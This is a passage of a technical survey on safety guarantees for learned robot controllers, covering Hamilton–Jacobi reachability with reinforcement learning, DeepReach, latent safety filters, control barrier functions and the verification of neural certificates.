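Repeated updates converge because each one brings any two estimates of $V$ closer together. If the estimates differ by at most one metre at every state, taking a maximum or a minimum can't increase the difference, and the factor $\gamma$ reduces it to at most $\gamma$ metres. After 500 updates with $\gamma = 0.99$, they differ by less than a centimetre. The equation therefore has only one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting estimate. A reinforcement learning algorithm can make these updates from samples. It takes an action, observes the next state and the margin, calculates the right-hand side and moves its estimate towards the result. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) had obtained the same kind of convergence with a related discounted formulation in *A Minimum Discounted Reward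 Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*.

The discount also distorts the safe set. Suppose the margin is 1 until a crash that no action can prevent, and −1 from then on. The true value $n$ steps before the crash is −1, but the discounted value is

$$V = 1 - 2\gamma^n$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is positive whenever the crash is at least seven steps away, so a doomed state counts as safe. The threshold is 69 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 693 with $\gamma = 0.999$. The error is always in this dangerous direction, because the present margin $l(x)$ is never smaller than the minimum in the equation and mixing it in can only raise the value. A positive value therefore no longer proves that a state is safe, although a negative value still proves that failure is unavoidable.

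Designers can compensate by having the filter intervene at a positive threshold instead of at zero. In the example with $\gamma = 0.99$, a threshold of 0.4 increases the warning before the crash from 68 steps to 119. A discount factor closer to 1 also reduces the distortion, but the estimates then converge more slowly.

Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, removed the distortion by changing what the value measures. They define a running reward $h$ that is zero outside the failure set and negative inside it, and use the ordinary discounted sum:

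$$V(x) = \max_{u}\left\{\, h(x,u) + \gamma\,V(x') \right\}$$

The best sum is zero if the system can avoid failure and negative if it can't, however far away the failure is, because discounting shrinks a penalty without changing its sign. The equation converges for any $\gamma$ below 1, and its solution marks the safe set exactly. Solanki and colleagues prove this for reaching a target and note that the avoidance case is analogous. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) has the same aim but uses a different equation.

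A trained network may have trouble with such a value function. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a single penalty of 1 received 69 steps ahead gives a value of about −0.0007, which a network could easily confuse with zero. All safe states have the same value, so the function also gives no warning as the system approaches danger. The proof covers deterministic systems without an opponent that chooses disturbances, so it leaves out the worst-case protection of the original game.

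These convergence results all assume exact updates at every state. A network only approximates the solution, and is most accurate where it has data. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that learning a good estimate takes many samples, which is a problem if the robot must stay safe while it collects them. Most of this training therefore happens in simulation, though *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) also reports experiments with a real soft robotic limb.

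### Training on the differential equation

DeepReach, Bansal and Tomlin's method, needs a model of the dynamics but no sample trajectories and no known values. Its network $V_\theta(x,t)$ takes a state and a time. For random states and times, the program calculates how far the network is from satisfying the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs inequality and adjusts the weights to reduce the error:

$$\big|V_\theta(x,T) - l(x)\big| \;+\; \lambda\,\left|\min\left\{\, l - V_\theta,\;\; \frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d \frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial x} f(x,u,d) \right\}\right|$$

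The first term makes the value equal the margin at the end time $T$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the first term, a constant such as −1 could again pass as a solution. The network first learns the values at the end time. Training then moves gradually to earlier times, so that the values at each time can build on the later values the network has already learned.

The error and the safe action both depend on the slopes of $V_\theta$. Most networks use piecewise linear units, whose slopes jump from one constant to another. Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions instead, which represent slopes much better. In their first test, networks with three other common types of unit had errors about ten times as large.

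| Task | State variables | Training time | Check against a known solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle avoids another, in relative coordinates | 3 | 16 hours | Mean squared error 0.00019 |
| The same task, with separate coordinates for each vehicle | 6 | 17 hours | Mean squared error 0.00021 |
| Two vehicles avoid a pursuer and each other | 9 | 20 hours | None available |
| Two cars pass a stranded car on a narrow road | 10 | 25 hours | None available |

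In the three-variable task, the learned unsafe set differed from the grid solution in 0.43% of the volume. Doubling the number of variables hardly changed the training time or the error, because the underlying game was the same. In the nine-variable task, DeepReach found starting positions that engineers miss when they use the usual shortcut of analysing each pair of vehicles separately. From these positions, the pursuer could force the two other vehicles to collide with each other. Bansal and Tomlin illustrated the two largest tasks with simulated trajectories but gave no failure rates.

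A network that satisfied the inequality exactly, at every state and time, would be the true value function. A small average error at random points guarantees much less, since the network may still be wrong near the edge of the safe set, where the filter has to decide whether to intervene. *ConDR* (2026) adds that training penalizes errors in both directions equally, so the network can label unsafe states as safe. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that prediction errors make theoretical guarantees difficult, and they expect to overcome the curse of dimensionality only in systems whose value function has a simple structure. Methods that check a network after training can restore part of the guarantee. For example, *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) turns certified bounds on the learning error into inner and outer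 limits on the true set.

Later versions changed how the network gets its training points. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) added a planner that simulates many possible action sequences and supplies approximate values for the network to fit. A final round of training gives extra weight to unsafe states that the network has labelled safe. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Park and Tu, 2026) proposed a simpler method that simulates trajectories under the best actions and worst disturbances according to the current network, adds noise, and trains the network on the resulting states.

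Park and Tu compared both methods with a standard network trained at uniformly random points. They sampled a million starting states and simulated the learned controller from each. The table shows the overlap between the states that the network labelled safe and those from which its controller avoided failure, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| System | State variables | Random points | With a planner | Steered trajectories |
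|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone between floor and ceiling | 2 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pursuit of one vehicle by another | 3 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small racing car | 7 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Publisher–subscriber benchmark | 40 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The number of state variables was a poor predictor of difficulty. Steering worked almost perfectly on the 40-variable benchmark, an adjustable test problem that Park and Tu also ran with up to 500 variables, but badly on the seven-variable car. On the car, the controller avoided failure from 72% of the starting states, compared with 82% for the planner-based method. At high speed the car's equations are numerically sensitive, so simulated trajectories drift from the real ones and the network trains on the wrong states.

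Other work requires less of the model or combines the two approaches. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (Li, Kan and colleagues, 2026) addresses systems for which no simple formula gives the best action. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) presents a method that works backwards in time, like DeepReach, but trains by reinforcement learning. Its experiments include races with a physical vehicle. The method still samples the entire state space, which becomes impractical for large systems that touch and move objects.

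### A learned opponent

Park and Tu's tests of systems with disturbances used the worst disturbance according to the network. If the network misjudges which disturbance is worst, the test is too easy. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when it includes a disturbance $d$, as in the form that *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives. For a deterministic system, this is

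$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,l(x) + \gamma \min\left\{\, l(x),\; \max_{u}\min_{d} V(x') \right\}$$

For a system with many continuous actions and disturbances, it is infeasible to try every combination at each step. ISAACS, which Kai-Chieh Hsu, Duy Nguyen and Jaime Fisac presented in 2023, trains a second policy, the adversary, to choose the disturbance. One network estimates $V$, which the controller learns to raise and the adversary learns to lower. As the controller improves, the adversary has to find new ways to make it fail.

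This replaces the worst disturbance within the bound with the worst one found in training. If the adversary is weak, the controller may treat a state as safe even though a stronger disturbance would make a crash unavoidable, just as it may when the disturbance bound is too narrow.

Training can also fail to converge, because the controller and the adversary keep changing in response to each other. *MAGICS* (2024) uses updates that account for how the two policies and the value network depend on one another, and proves that training then converges locally to an equilibrium. Even at this equilibrium, a very different disturbance could be worse than any the adversary has tried.

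Later methods use the adversary in other ways. Gameplay filters simulate a game between the controller and the adversary while the robot is running and reject an action if the controller would lose. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes MADR, which extends the planner-based version of DeepReach to adversarial disturbances. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses adversarial training to construct barrier functions.

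### From coordinates to camera images

All these methods assume that someone can write down the state and the failure set. For a robot that picks up an open bag of sweets, they would have to describe the position of every sweet, the shape of the soft bag and the forces between them. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) let the robot learn this from camera images.

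Their method uses a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what the robot will observe after an action. An encoder compresses images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and a transition model predicts the next latent state. A classifier trained on labelled images separates failures, such as spilled sweets, from everything else, and its output replaces the margin $l$. The method then solves the discounted safety Bellman equation on trajectories that the world model predicts, so this step causes no real accidents. The resulting *latent safety filter* checks the predicted next state and switches to a learned safe policy if that state's value is too low.

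Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid gives the correct safe set. The filter saw images and the car's heading, while a comparison filter received the true state. The image-based policy avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting states where one was avoidable, and the comparison policy did so from 246. The image-based filter was slightly more cautious. It wrongly labelled 0.3% of all states safe, compared with 1.1% for the comparison filter.

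In the next simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The latent state consisted of 544 numbers. In one recorded failure, the filter's value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier did not detect the failure until step 28, after they had fallen.

| Controller, 50 runs each | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
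|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Filter on estimated failure risk, loose threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Filter on estimated failure risk, strict threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The comparison filter used the same world model and classifier but learned the probability of failure, as in a constrained Markov decision process. Tightening its threshold mostly stopped the arm from finishing the task.

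The team then used a real Franka arm with two cameras and an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recorded trajectories, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were lifts without a spill and 150 were lifts with one. They produced a bad policy by training it on lifts from the closed end of a bag that they had secretly sealed. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. A gap that large would be unlikely if the filter had no effect, but with 15 runs the true spill rate with the filter could be between about 8% and 55%. The filter didn't interfere with a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

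The filter also worked for Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the transition model had not learned how a stiff bag moves.

This method lacks much of the original guarantee. The classifier only approximates the failure set, and the value network only approximates the solution. The equation also uses the world model's average prediction instead of the worst-case disturbance. Nakamura and colleagues say their implementation lacks formal assurances. Even a perfect solution would protect the robot only from failures that its world model can predict, so the training data must include some real failures.

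Compression into a latent state can also discard the information needed to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe and an unsafe state may share a latent state, so the filter has to treat them alike. For example, no threshold can separate two bags that look identical if one is torn underneath.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) brings back something like a disturbance bound. Its filter compares each predicted latent state with the one that the encoder infers from the next image. It uses these errors to build a set of plausible latent states, then takes the lowest safety value in that set. The set grows when recent predictions have been poor, much as the quadrotor's confidence test reacted to unexpected measurements near the fan. But the filter can't detect a danger that the encoder leaves out,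 because the predicted and inferred states would still agree.

### Safety rules that change with the task

A latent safety filter normally has one fixed failure set, so a new rule requires retraining. *AnySafe* (2025) trains a single filter for many possible rules and lets the user choose one with an image of what the robot must avoid.

Other systems accept rules in natural language. *From Words to Safety* (2025) uses a language model to translate an instruction for a mobile robot into a structured rule. The system then locates the relevant objects in three dimensions and enforces the rule with a planning-based filter. An engineer can inspect the translated rule before the robot moves.

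In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) feed the untranslated instruction, two camera views and the arm's position into part of π0.5, an existing model that controls robots from images and text. That part outputs a list of 2,048 numbers, from which a safety network estimates the value of each action. The same filter can therefore respond to "avoid the milk box" in one run and "avoid the wine bottle" in the next. The researchers tested it in simulation, with 50 scenes per task, and trained a second version that received the exact positions of all objects instead of images.

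| Task | Result | No filter | Filter with exact positions | Filter with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block past obstacles | Collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| | Task completed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wipe a table | Collisions | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| | Dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stack three blocks | Grasped in the right order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| | Stack completed | 0% | 48% | 52% |
| Stack four blocks | Grasped in the right order | 0% | 94% | 64% |
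| | Stack completed | 0% | 14% | 0% |

The zeros for stacking without a filter are by design, because the unfiltered controller always reached for the nearest block, which was always the wrong one. The filter followed the instructions well here, but it was much worse at preventing collisions. Poor vision explains only part of this. In the first task, collisions were just as frequent when the filter was given exact positions, so the learned values or the learned safe policy must also have been at fault. On the wiping task with exact positions, using a separate filter for each object reduced collisions to 18%, compared with 48% for the shared filter.

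A filter could also reduce collisions by keeping the arm away from everything. To test for this, Tabbara and colleagues steered the arm towards either the forbidden object or a permitted one. In the block-moving scenes, it touched the permitted object in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%. With objects absent from the filter's training data, the figures were 60% and 52%, so the filter barely distinguished between them.

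Training the filter also required a program that detects when the robot has broken a rule. In simulation, the distance to the forbidden object is enough to determine this. For a real kitchen, Tabbara and colleagues considered using models that interpret images and text. They tested eleven on 250 images that showed failures and 250 that did not. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56% of the failures, and two others detected none. The team therefore kept the simulator's distances as the training signal.

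## Barrier functions and the checking of learned certificates

A filter that switches to a safe policy only at the edge of the safe set can act abruptly, because it leaves the learner completely free until the last moment. A *control barrier function* makes the filter act earlier and more gently. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, require that every state in the set has an action that stops $h$ from falling too fast:

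$$\max_{u}\; \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the edge of the set, $h$ is large and can decrease quickly, but at the edge it is zero and can't decrease, so the system can't leave the set.

The filter chooses the allowed action closest to the learner's proposal $\pi_L(x)$:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\; \|u - \pi_L(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

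Suppose a robot is 0.1 m from a wall and its action sets its speed directly. Let $h$ be the distance to the wall and $\alpha(h) = 2h$. The distance may then shrink by at most $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ metres per second, so if the learner's action is 1 m/s towards the wall, the filter reduces it to 0.2 m/s. At half a metre or more from the wall, the filter would allow the full 1 m/s. A robot that always drives at the limit slows as it approaches. After one second it is 1.4 cm from the wall, and it never reaches the wall. With a steeper function, such as $\alpha(h) = 20h$, the filter would not slow the robot until it was 5 cm away.

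For many machines, $\dot h$ depends linearly on the action. Finding the closest allowed action is then a quadratic programme, which a robot's computer can solve in real time.

### Barrier functions and the safety value function

Tonkens and Herbert call a function with the right sign a candidate until someone has shown that, at every point in the set, some allowed action meets the condition. The distance to the wall fails this test once the robot has momentum. Suppose the action sets the robot's acceleration, and the robot can brake at 2 m/s² at most. If it is moving toward the wall at 1 m/s, it needs $1^2/(2 \times 2) = 0.25$ metres to stop, so at 0.1 metres a crash is unavoidable. The distance is then shrinking at 1 m/s whatever the robot does, and no action meets the condition.

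A valid barrier function subtracts the stopping distance, as the safety value function did for the falling quadrotor:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $d$ is the distance, $v$ the speed towards the wall and $a$ the strongest braking. Full braking keeps $h$ constant, so the condition holds wherever $h \ge 0$.

In general, the safety value function is a valid barrier function wherever it has a well-defined slope, and it covers the whole safe set. Functions that engineers write by hand often cover less but are much easier to obtain. Tonkens and Herbert combine the two by starting the reachability computation from a handwritten candidate instead of from the margin to failure. They prove that no round of the computation makes the function less safe, and that the function is valid once the computation converges. Engineers can also use the method to adapt an existing function to a stronger wind.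 The method still needs a grid, so they typically consider systems with at most six state variables.

### A filter for human drivers

Abrupt corrections are a particular problem when the filter supervises a person. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built a barrier-function filter for people driving in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. The team, from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, had no equations for the simulated car and so could not calculate $\dot h$. They used reinforcement learning to train a network $Q(x,u)$ that predicts the smallest future margin if the car takes action $u$ now and drives as safely as possible afterwards. The margin is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest car, whichever is smaller. The barrier condition then becomes

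$$Q(x,u) \ge \gamma V(x)$$

where $V(x)$ is the value of the safest action. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, an action may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin in one step. The network takes in 133 numbers about the car and its surroundings, and training lasted more than three weeks.

The team recruited 83 unpaid volunteers at their university and divided them into three groups with similar driving experience. Most had little or no experience with racing. One group of 29 drove with the barrier filter. Another 29 drove with a last-resort filter, which used the same network but took over completely when $V$ reached zero. The remaining 25 had no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in their assigned condition, then five more without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told all participants that they might receive AI assistance, to control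 for a placebo effect.

Drivers with the barrier filter had almost no accidents and left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. Collisions did not differ significantly between any of the groups. One likely reason is that the team had not trained the filter against a hostile opponent. The team had left this out because an opponent that could swerve into the car at any time would make overtaking impossible.

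The barrier filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter (30.3% of the driving time compared with 19.7%), but its corrections were smaller, averaging 0.184 compared with 0.305 on controls that run from −1 to 1. Drivers using the barrier filter felt more in control and found the drive smoother than those using the last-resort filter, and they were more satisfied than either of the other groups. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, so the study's clearest finding is that people prefer early, small corrections to late, large ones.

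Oh and colleagues also conclude that the barrier filter does not reduce drivers' sense of control compared with driving unassisted. The evidence for this is weaker, because unassisted drivers gave higher ratings on average, and with fewer than 30 people per group, a real difference might not reach statistical significance. The team also warns that drivers may come to rely on the filter and fail to improve their own skills.

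The filter's guarantee holds only if the trained network is a valid barrier function, which Oh and colleagues did not verify. Their study therefore doesn't establish the claim in a popular account from Princeton, d'Oleire Uquillas's *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, that the filter lets drivers skim the edge "but never cross it".

### Searching for counterexamples

A barrier or Lyapunov function is called a *certificate* because the system is safe or stable if the function meets certain conditions at every state. Training a network on samples can't establish that it meets them everywhere, because it may satisfy them at every sample and violate them in between. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) addresses this with a loop between a learner, which proposes a policy and a Lyapunov function $L$, and a solver, which looks for states where the proposal violates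 the conditions.

The learner adjusts both at once to reduce the average violation over $N$ sampled states:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max(0,-L(x_i)) + \max(0,\dot L(x_i))\Big) + L(0)^2$$

The three terms penalise values below zero, rising values, and nonzero values at the target. The policy starts from a standard linear controller because a random one rarely leads to a good solution.

The solver, a program called dReal, then searches the whole region for a state that satisfies

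$$\|x\|^2 \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \big(L(x) \le 0 \;\text{ or }\; \dot L(x) \ge 0\big)$$

If the solver finds a state that violates the certificate's conditions, that state joins the training data and training resumes. If it proves that no such state exists, the certificate holds. The solver tolerates small numerical errors, so it sometimes reports a state that violates nothing, but it never misses a real violation. A false report does no harm, because the state becomes one more training example.

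For example, suppose that under the current policy a system obeys $\dot x = -x + x^3$, and the learner proposes $L = x^2$. Then

$$\dot L = -2x^2(1 - x^2)$$

which is negative as long as $|x| < 1$. If all the samples lie between −0.9 and 0.9, the learner sees no violation. But if the certificate has to cover everything up to $|x| = 1.2$, the solver can return $x = 1.1$, where $L$ is rising. No other choice of $L$ would help, because the system really does run away from there. The learner has to change the policy. Adding a correction of $-0.5x$ gives $\dot L = -2x^2(1.5 - x^2)$, which is negative over the whole range except at the target, and the search comes up empty.

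Chang and colleagues tested the loop on four simulated systems and reported regions of attraction three to six times as large as those of the linear controller. For a pendulum, they proved that the conditions hold within a radius of 6 around the upright state. An older method based on polynomials had found a region measuring 1.75 by 1.2.

The proofs have two gaps. The condition $\|x\|^2 \ge \varepsilon$ leaves out a small ball around the target, where the solver would run into numerical trouble, so the proofs don't show that the system settles at the target itself. To let the solver finish, the team also slightly relaxed the conditions for a hovering fan with six state variables and a two-link robot with four. The solver took about 80 times as long for the fan as for the pendulum, and more than 700 times as long for the two-link robot.

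### Verifying whole regions at once

Later verifiers gain speed by calculating bounds instead of solving the exact formula. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how alpha-beta-CROWN, one of the leading tools, works. The tool takes a box of states and replaces each curved or kinked part of the calculation with straight lines that lie above and below it. It combines these lines into a lower bound on the quantity that must be positive. If the bound is positive across the box, the condition holds at every state inside it. Otherwise, the tool splits the box and tries again on the smaller boxes.

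Suppose it has to prove that

$$F(x) = \max(0,x) - 0.5x + 0.1$$

is positive for every $x$ between −1 and 1. Since $\max(0,x)$ is never below zero, $F$ is at least $0.1 - 0.5x$. At $x = 1$ this bound is −0.4, which proves nothing. After a split at zero, $\max(0,x)$ is exactly 0 in the left half and exactly $x$ in the right half. Both halves now give a lower bound of 0.1, and the proof is complete. A better line can sometimes avoid the split. In this example, $0.5x$ also lies below $\max(0,x)$, and it gives a bound of 0.1 straight away.

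A graphics processor can check tens of thousands of boxes at once. If time runs out before every box has passed, the tool returns "unknown", which is not evidence that the certificate is wrong.

Barrier functions are harder to verify in this way because their condition involves the slope of the network as well as its value. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on the slope and compares the resulting method with dReal on identical networks. The new method took 1.7 seconds where dReal took 635, and 5.8 seconds where dReal took 1,820. On two other problems, dReal ran out of time. One of these used the largest network in the study, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, which the new method verified in under two and a half minutes. Network size was not the only difficulty, since a network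 with two layers of 64 units took 36 minutes and required about three million regions.

Faster checking has not removed the limit on the number of state variables. Chang and colleagues' fan had six state variables, as did the quadrotor that Long and colleagues verified in 2025 with bounds over boxes. The driving filter's network takes 133 inputs. Splitting each input in half once would produce $2^{133}$ boxes, or about $10^{40}$. A verifier does not have to split every input, but its bounds must be tight enough to avoid most of the splits.

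The choice of training method can make verification easier. Training on counterexamples fixes individual violations, but Li and colleagues point out that the resulting network may still be hard to verify, and that the loop of finding counterexamples and retraining often needs a carefully chosen starting point. They propose certified training, which includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective, so the network learns to satisfy the conditions with bounds that are easy to prove. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, certified training made verification five times faster than training on counterexamples did. *PolarNet* (2026) notes that the counterexample loop is still in use. Some newer methods build the network so that $L$ is positive everywhere except at the target, which leaves only the decrease condition to check.

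### Probabilities in place of proofs

For larger systems, engineers can draw random scenarios and count failures. If a fraction $p$ of states are bad, the chance that $N$ independent samples all miss them is $(1-p)^N$. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $p = 0.03\%$, this is about 5%. Long and colleagues found no violation of their relaxed condition at 10,000 random states for the pendulum, so they could say with 95% confidence that the condition fails at no more than about 0.03% of states.

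Even with that figure, a run through 1,000 independently chosen states could have a 26% chance of meeting a bad one. Sampling whole runs is more useful because it bounds the accident rate directly. If 3,000 runs pass without an accident, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% per run. Both calculations require independent samples from the same distribution as the situations the robot will face. The engineer must also finalize the controller before drawing the samples, because a controller trained on them could pass by fitting only those scenarios.

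Hsu and colleagues consider such guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where rare failures may be acceptable. They are more sceptical about self-driving cars, because many of the most dangerous events are so rare that they hardly affect the statistics.

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's errors on a set of calibration examples to set a safety margin that holds for a new prediction with at least a chosen probability. For example, an engineer might have 99 examples of how far a network overestimated safety values. If the 90th smallest overestimate is 0.2 m, the true value for a new example has at least a 90% probability of being no lower than the network's prediction minus 0.2 m. This guarantee holds however the network works, provided that the calibration examples and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information.

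Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, point out that a robot's trajectory breaks this assumption, since each state depends on the one before. They use a version that adjusts the margin during operation. Let $a$ be the error rate that the designer accepts and $a_t$ the rate that the filter currently aims for. After each step,

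$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \lambda\,(a - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last prediction was too optimistic by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise. With $a = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, an error lowers the rate by 0.045 and makes the filter more cautious, while a correct prediction raises it by 0.005. One error cancels nine correct predictions, so the long-run error rate settles at 10%. If $a_t$ also starts at 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the observed rate is within $19/T$ of this after $T$ steps. That is within two percentage points after 1,000 steps, but it says almost nothing after 20.

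In simulations of a car and in a Safety Gymnasium task, this filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft. It covers an average over time, so errors may still cluster at the worst moment. The filter also compares the network's prediction with a value that the same network calculates one step later, so it records no error if the network misses a hazard at both steps.

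### The model and the world

A formal proof covers every state, but only for the equations given to the verifier. Critics can therefore object that a certificate proves something only about the model, not the machine. Even a small difference between the two can cause a collision in the example of the robot near the wall. Suppose the floor slopes, so that the robot drifts towards the wall at 0.05 m/s on top of its commanded speed. The barrier function is valid for the model, and the filter applies it correctly, but a robot that starts 0.1 m from the wall and drives at the limit still hits it after 0.8 seconds.

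Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, make the same criticism of much work on barrier functions, which assumes that a function built for the model also holds for the real system. They warn that this assumption can easily fail when the model is poor, and that the failure is hard to detect.

One remedy is to build a disturbance bound into the barrier condition. If the filter allows for a drift of up to 0.05 m/s, then at 0.1 m from the wall it permits only 0.15 m/s, and within 2.5 cm it makes the robot back away. The robot is then safe for any drift up to that limit. Li and colleagues show how a verifier can check such a condition by treating the disturbance as an extra input.

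As with any disturbance bound, the guarantee fails if the real drift exceeds the limit, so the objection now applies to how the limit is set. Wang and colleagues train several networks on the same data and set the limit by how much their predictions differ. They prove that the resulting safe set lies within the true one if the real model error stays within the limit everywhere. But they call this disagreement a heuristic measure, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same error.

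Other researchers derive the limit from measurements. Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, train one network to learn the dynamics and another to find a policy and a Lyapunov function, which a solver then verifies. As *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) explains, extending the counterexample loop to unknown systems requires an error bound based on how fast the dynamics can change. Suppose the model is wrong by at most 0.01 m/s at the measured points, every state lies within 2 cm of a measured point, and the error changes by at most 2 m/s per metre. Then the error is at most $0.01 + 2 \times 0.02 = 0.05$ m/s everywhere. The first two numbers come from data, but the third is an assumption about unmeasured states, though knowledge of the machine's physics may support it.

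Hsu and colleagues reply that a guarantee means only that a particular kind of failure will not happen under stated conditions. Critics often misread it as a promise of absolute safety, which is impossible. Engineers of self-driving cars call the stated conditions the *operational design domain*, which may specify the weather, the type of road or the time of day. The Princeton filter's domain was one model of car on one circuit, in ideal weather with no wind.

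This reply is correct but incomplete, and it makes certificates more useful than the objection suggests. It is hard to test whether a robot is safe, but an engineer can measure before deployment whether it ever drifts by more than 0.05 m/s, and can monitor the drift during use, as Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor did in flight. However, someone still has to detect when the system leaves its domain, early enough to respond safely.

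## What made the transfer work and whom it reached

Lyapunov and reachability methods entered machine learning through a few papers whose authors read and criticised one another's work. *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto, 2000) proposed the combination for tasks in which an agent must reach a target at minimum cost. Two years later, Perkins and Barto developed the proposal into theorems and experiments. From 2017 on, the teams around Fisac, Berkenkamp and Chow took up the subject, and each identified something the earlier work lacked.

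### The citation chain

Perkins and Barto credit Kalman and Bertram with applying Lyapunov's method to systems that move in discrete steps, and Meyn and Tweedie with applying it to random ones. Those results did not allow for a learner that picks actions in ways the designer can't predict, so Perkins and Barto proved versions that hold whatever the learner picks. They also restated control engineers' aims in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, as properties of a set of states: the system stays in the set, reaches it, keeps returning to it or converges to it.

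Fisac and colleagues begin their survey of earlier work with this method. They grant that its guarantees are solid, but say that switching among ready-made controllers leaves the agent little freedom. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to find the safe controllers. Chow and colleagues credit Perkins and Barto with the first study of Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning, but object that both Perkins and Barto and Berkenkamp's team rely on hand-crafted functions, with no guidance on how to choose one that lets the agent perform well. This objection is a little unfair to Berkenkamp's team, who assumed a given function in their theory but took one from the value function in their experiment.

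The Lyapunov and reachability researchers also knew each other's work. Berkenkamp and colleagues cite the 2014 reachability paper by Akametalu and colleagues, and note that its guarantees depend on a differential equation that a computer solves only approximately. Fisac and colleagues mention research that learned the dynamics with Gaussian processes and proved a region of attraction, a description that fits Berkenkamp's earlier papers. They object that this research did not consider states the system must avoid.

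By the working definition of a deliberate import, researchers have to name their source, keep its theorem and state which assumption the learner breaks. The four main papers compare as follows:

| Paper | Result taken from control theory | Assumption that a learner breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perkins and Barto | A system that keeps descending a Lyapunov function reaches its target | A known controller picks the actions |
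| Fisac and colleagues | The safe policy from a game against the disturbance keeps the system out of the failure set | The disturbance stays within the assumed bound |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | If the function falls throughout a level set, that set is a region of attraction | The dynamics are known |
| Chow and colleagues | A local descent condition gives a global guarantee | The Lyapunov function is known exactly |

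The paper by Chow and colleagues is a borderline case. It cites Khalil's *Nonlinear Systems*, the control textbook that Berkenkamp and colleagues also cite, but uses none of the book's stability theorems. Its safety proof comes from the Bellman equation and bounds an expected cost. The paper counts as an import only if borrowing the descent argument is enough.

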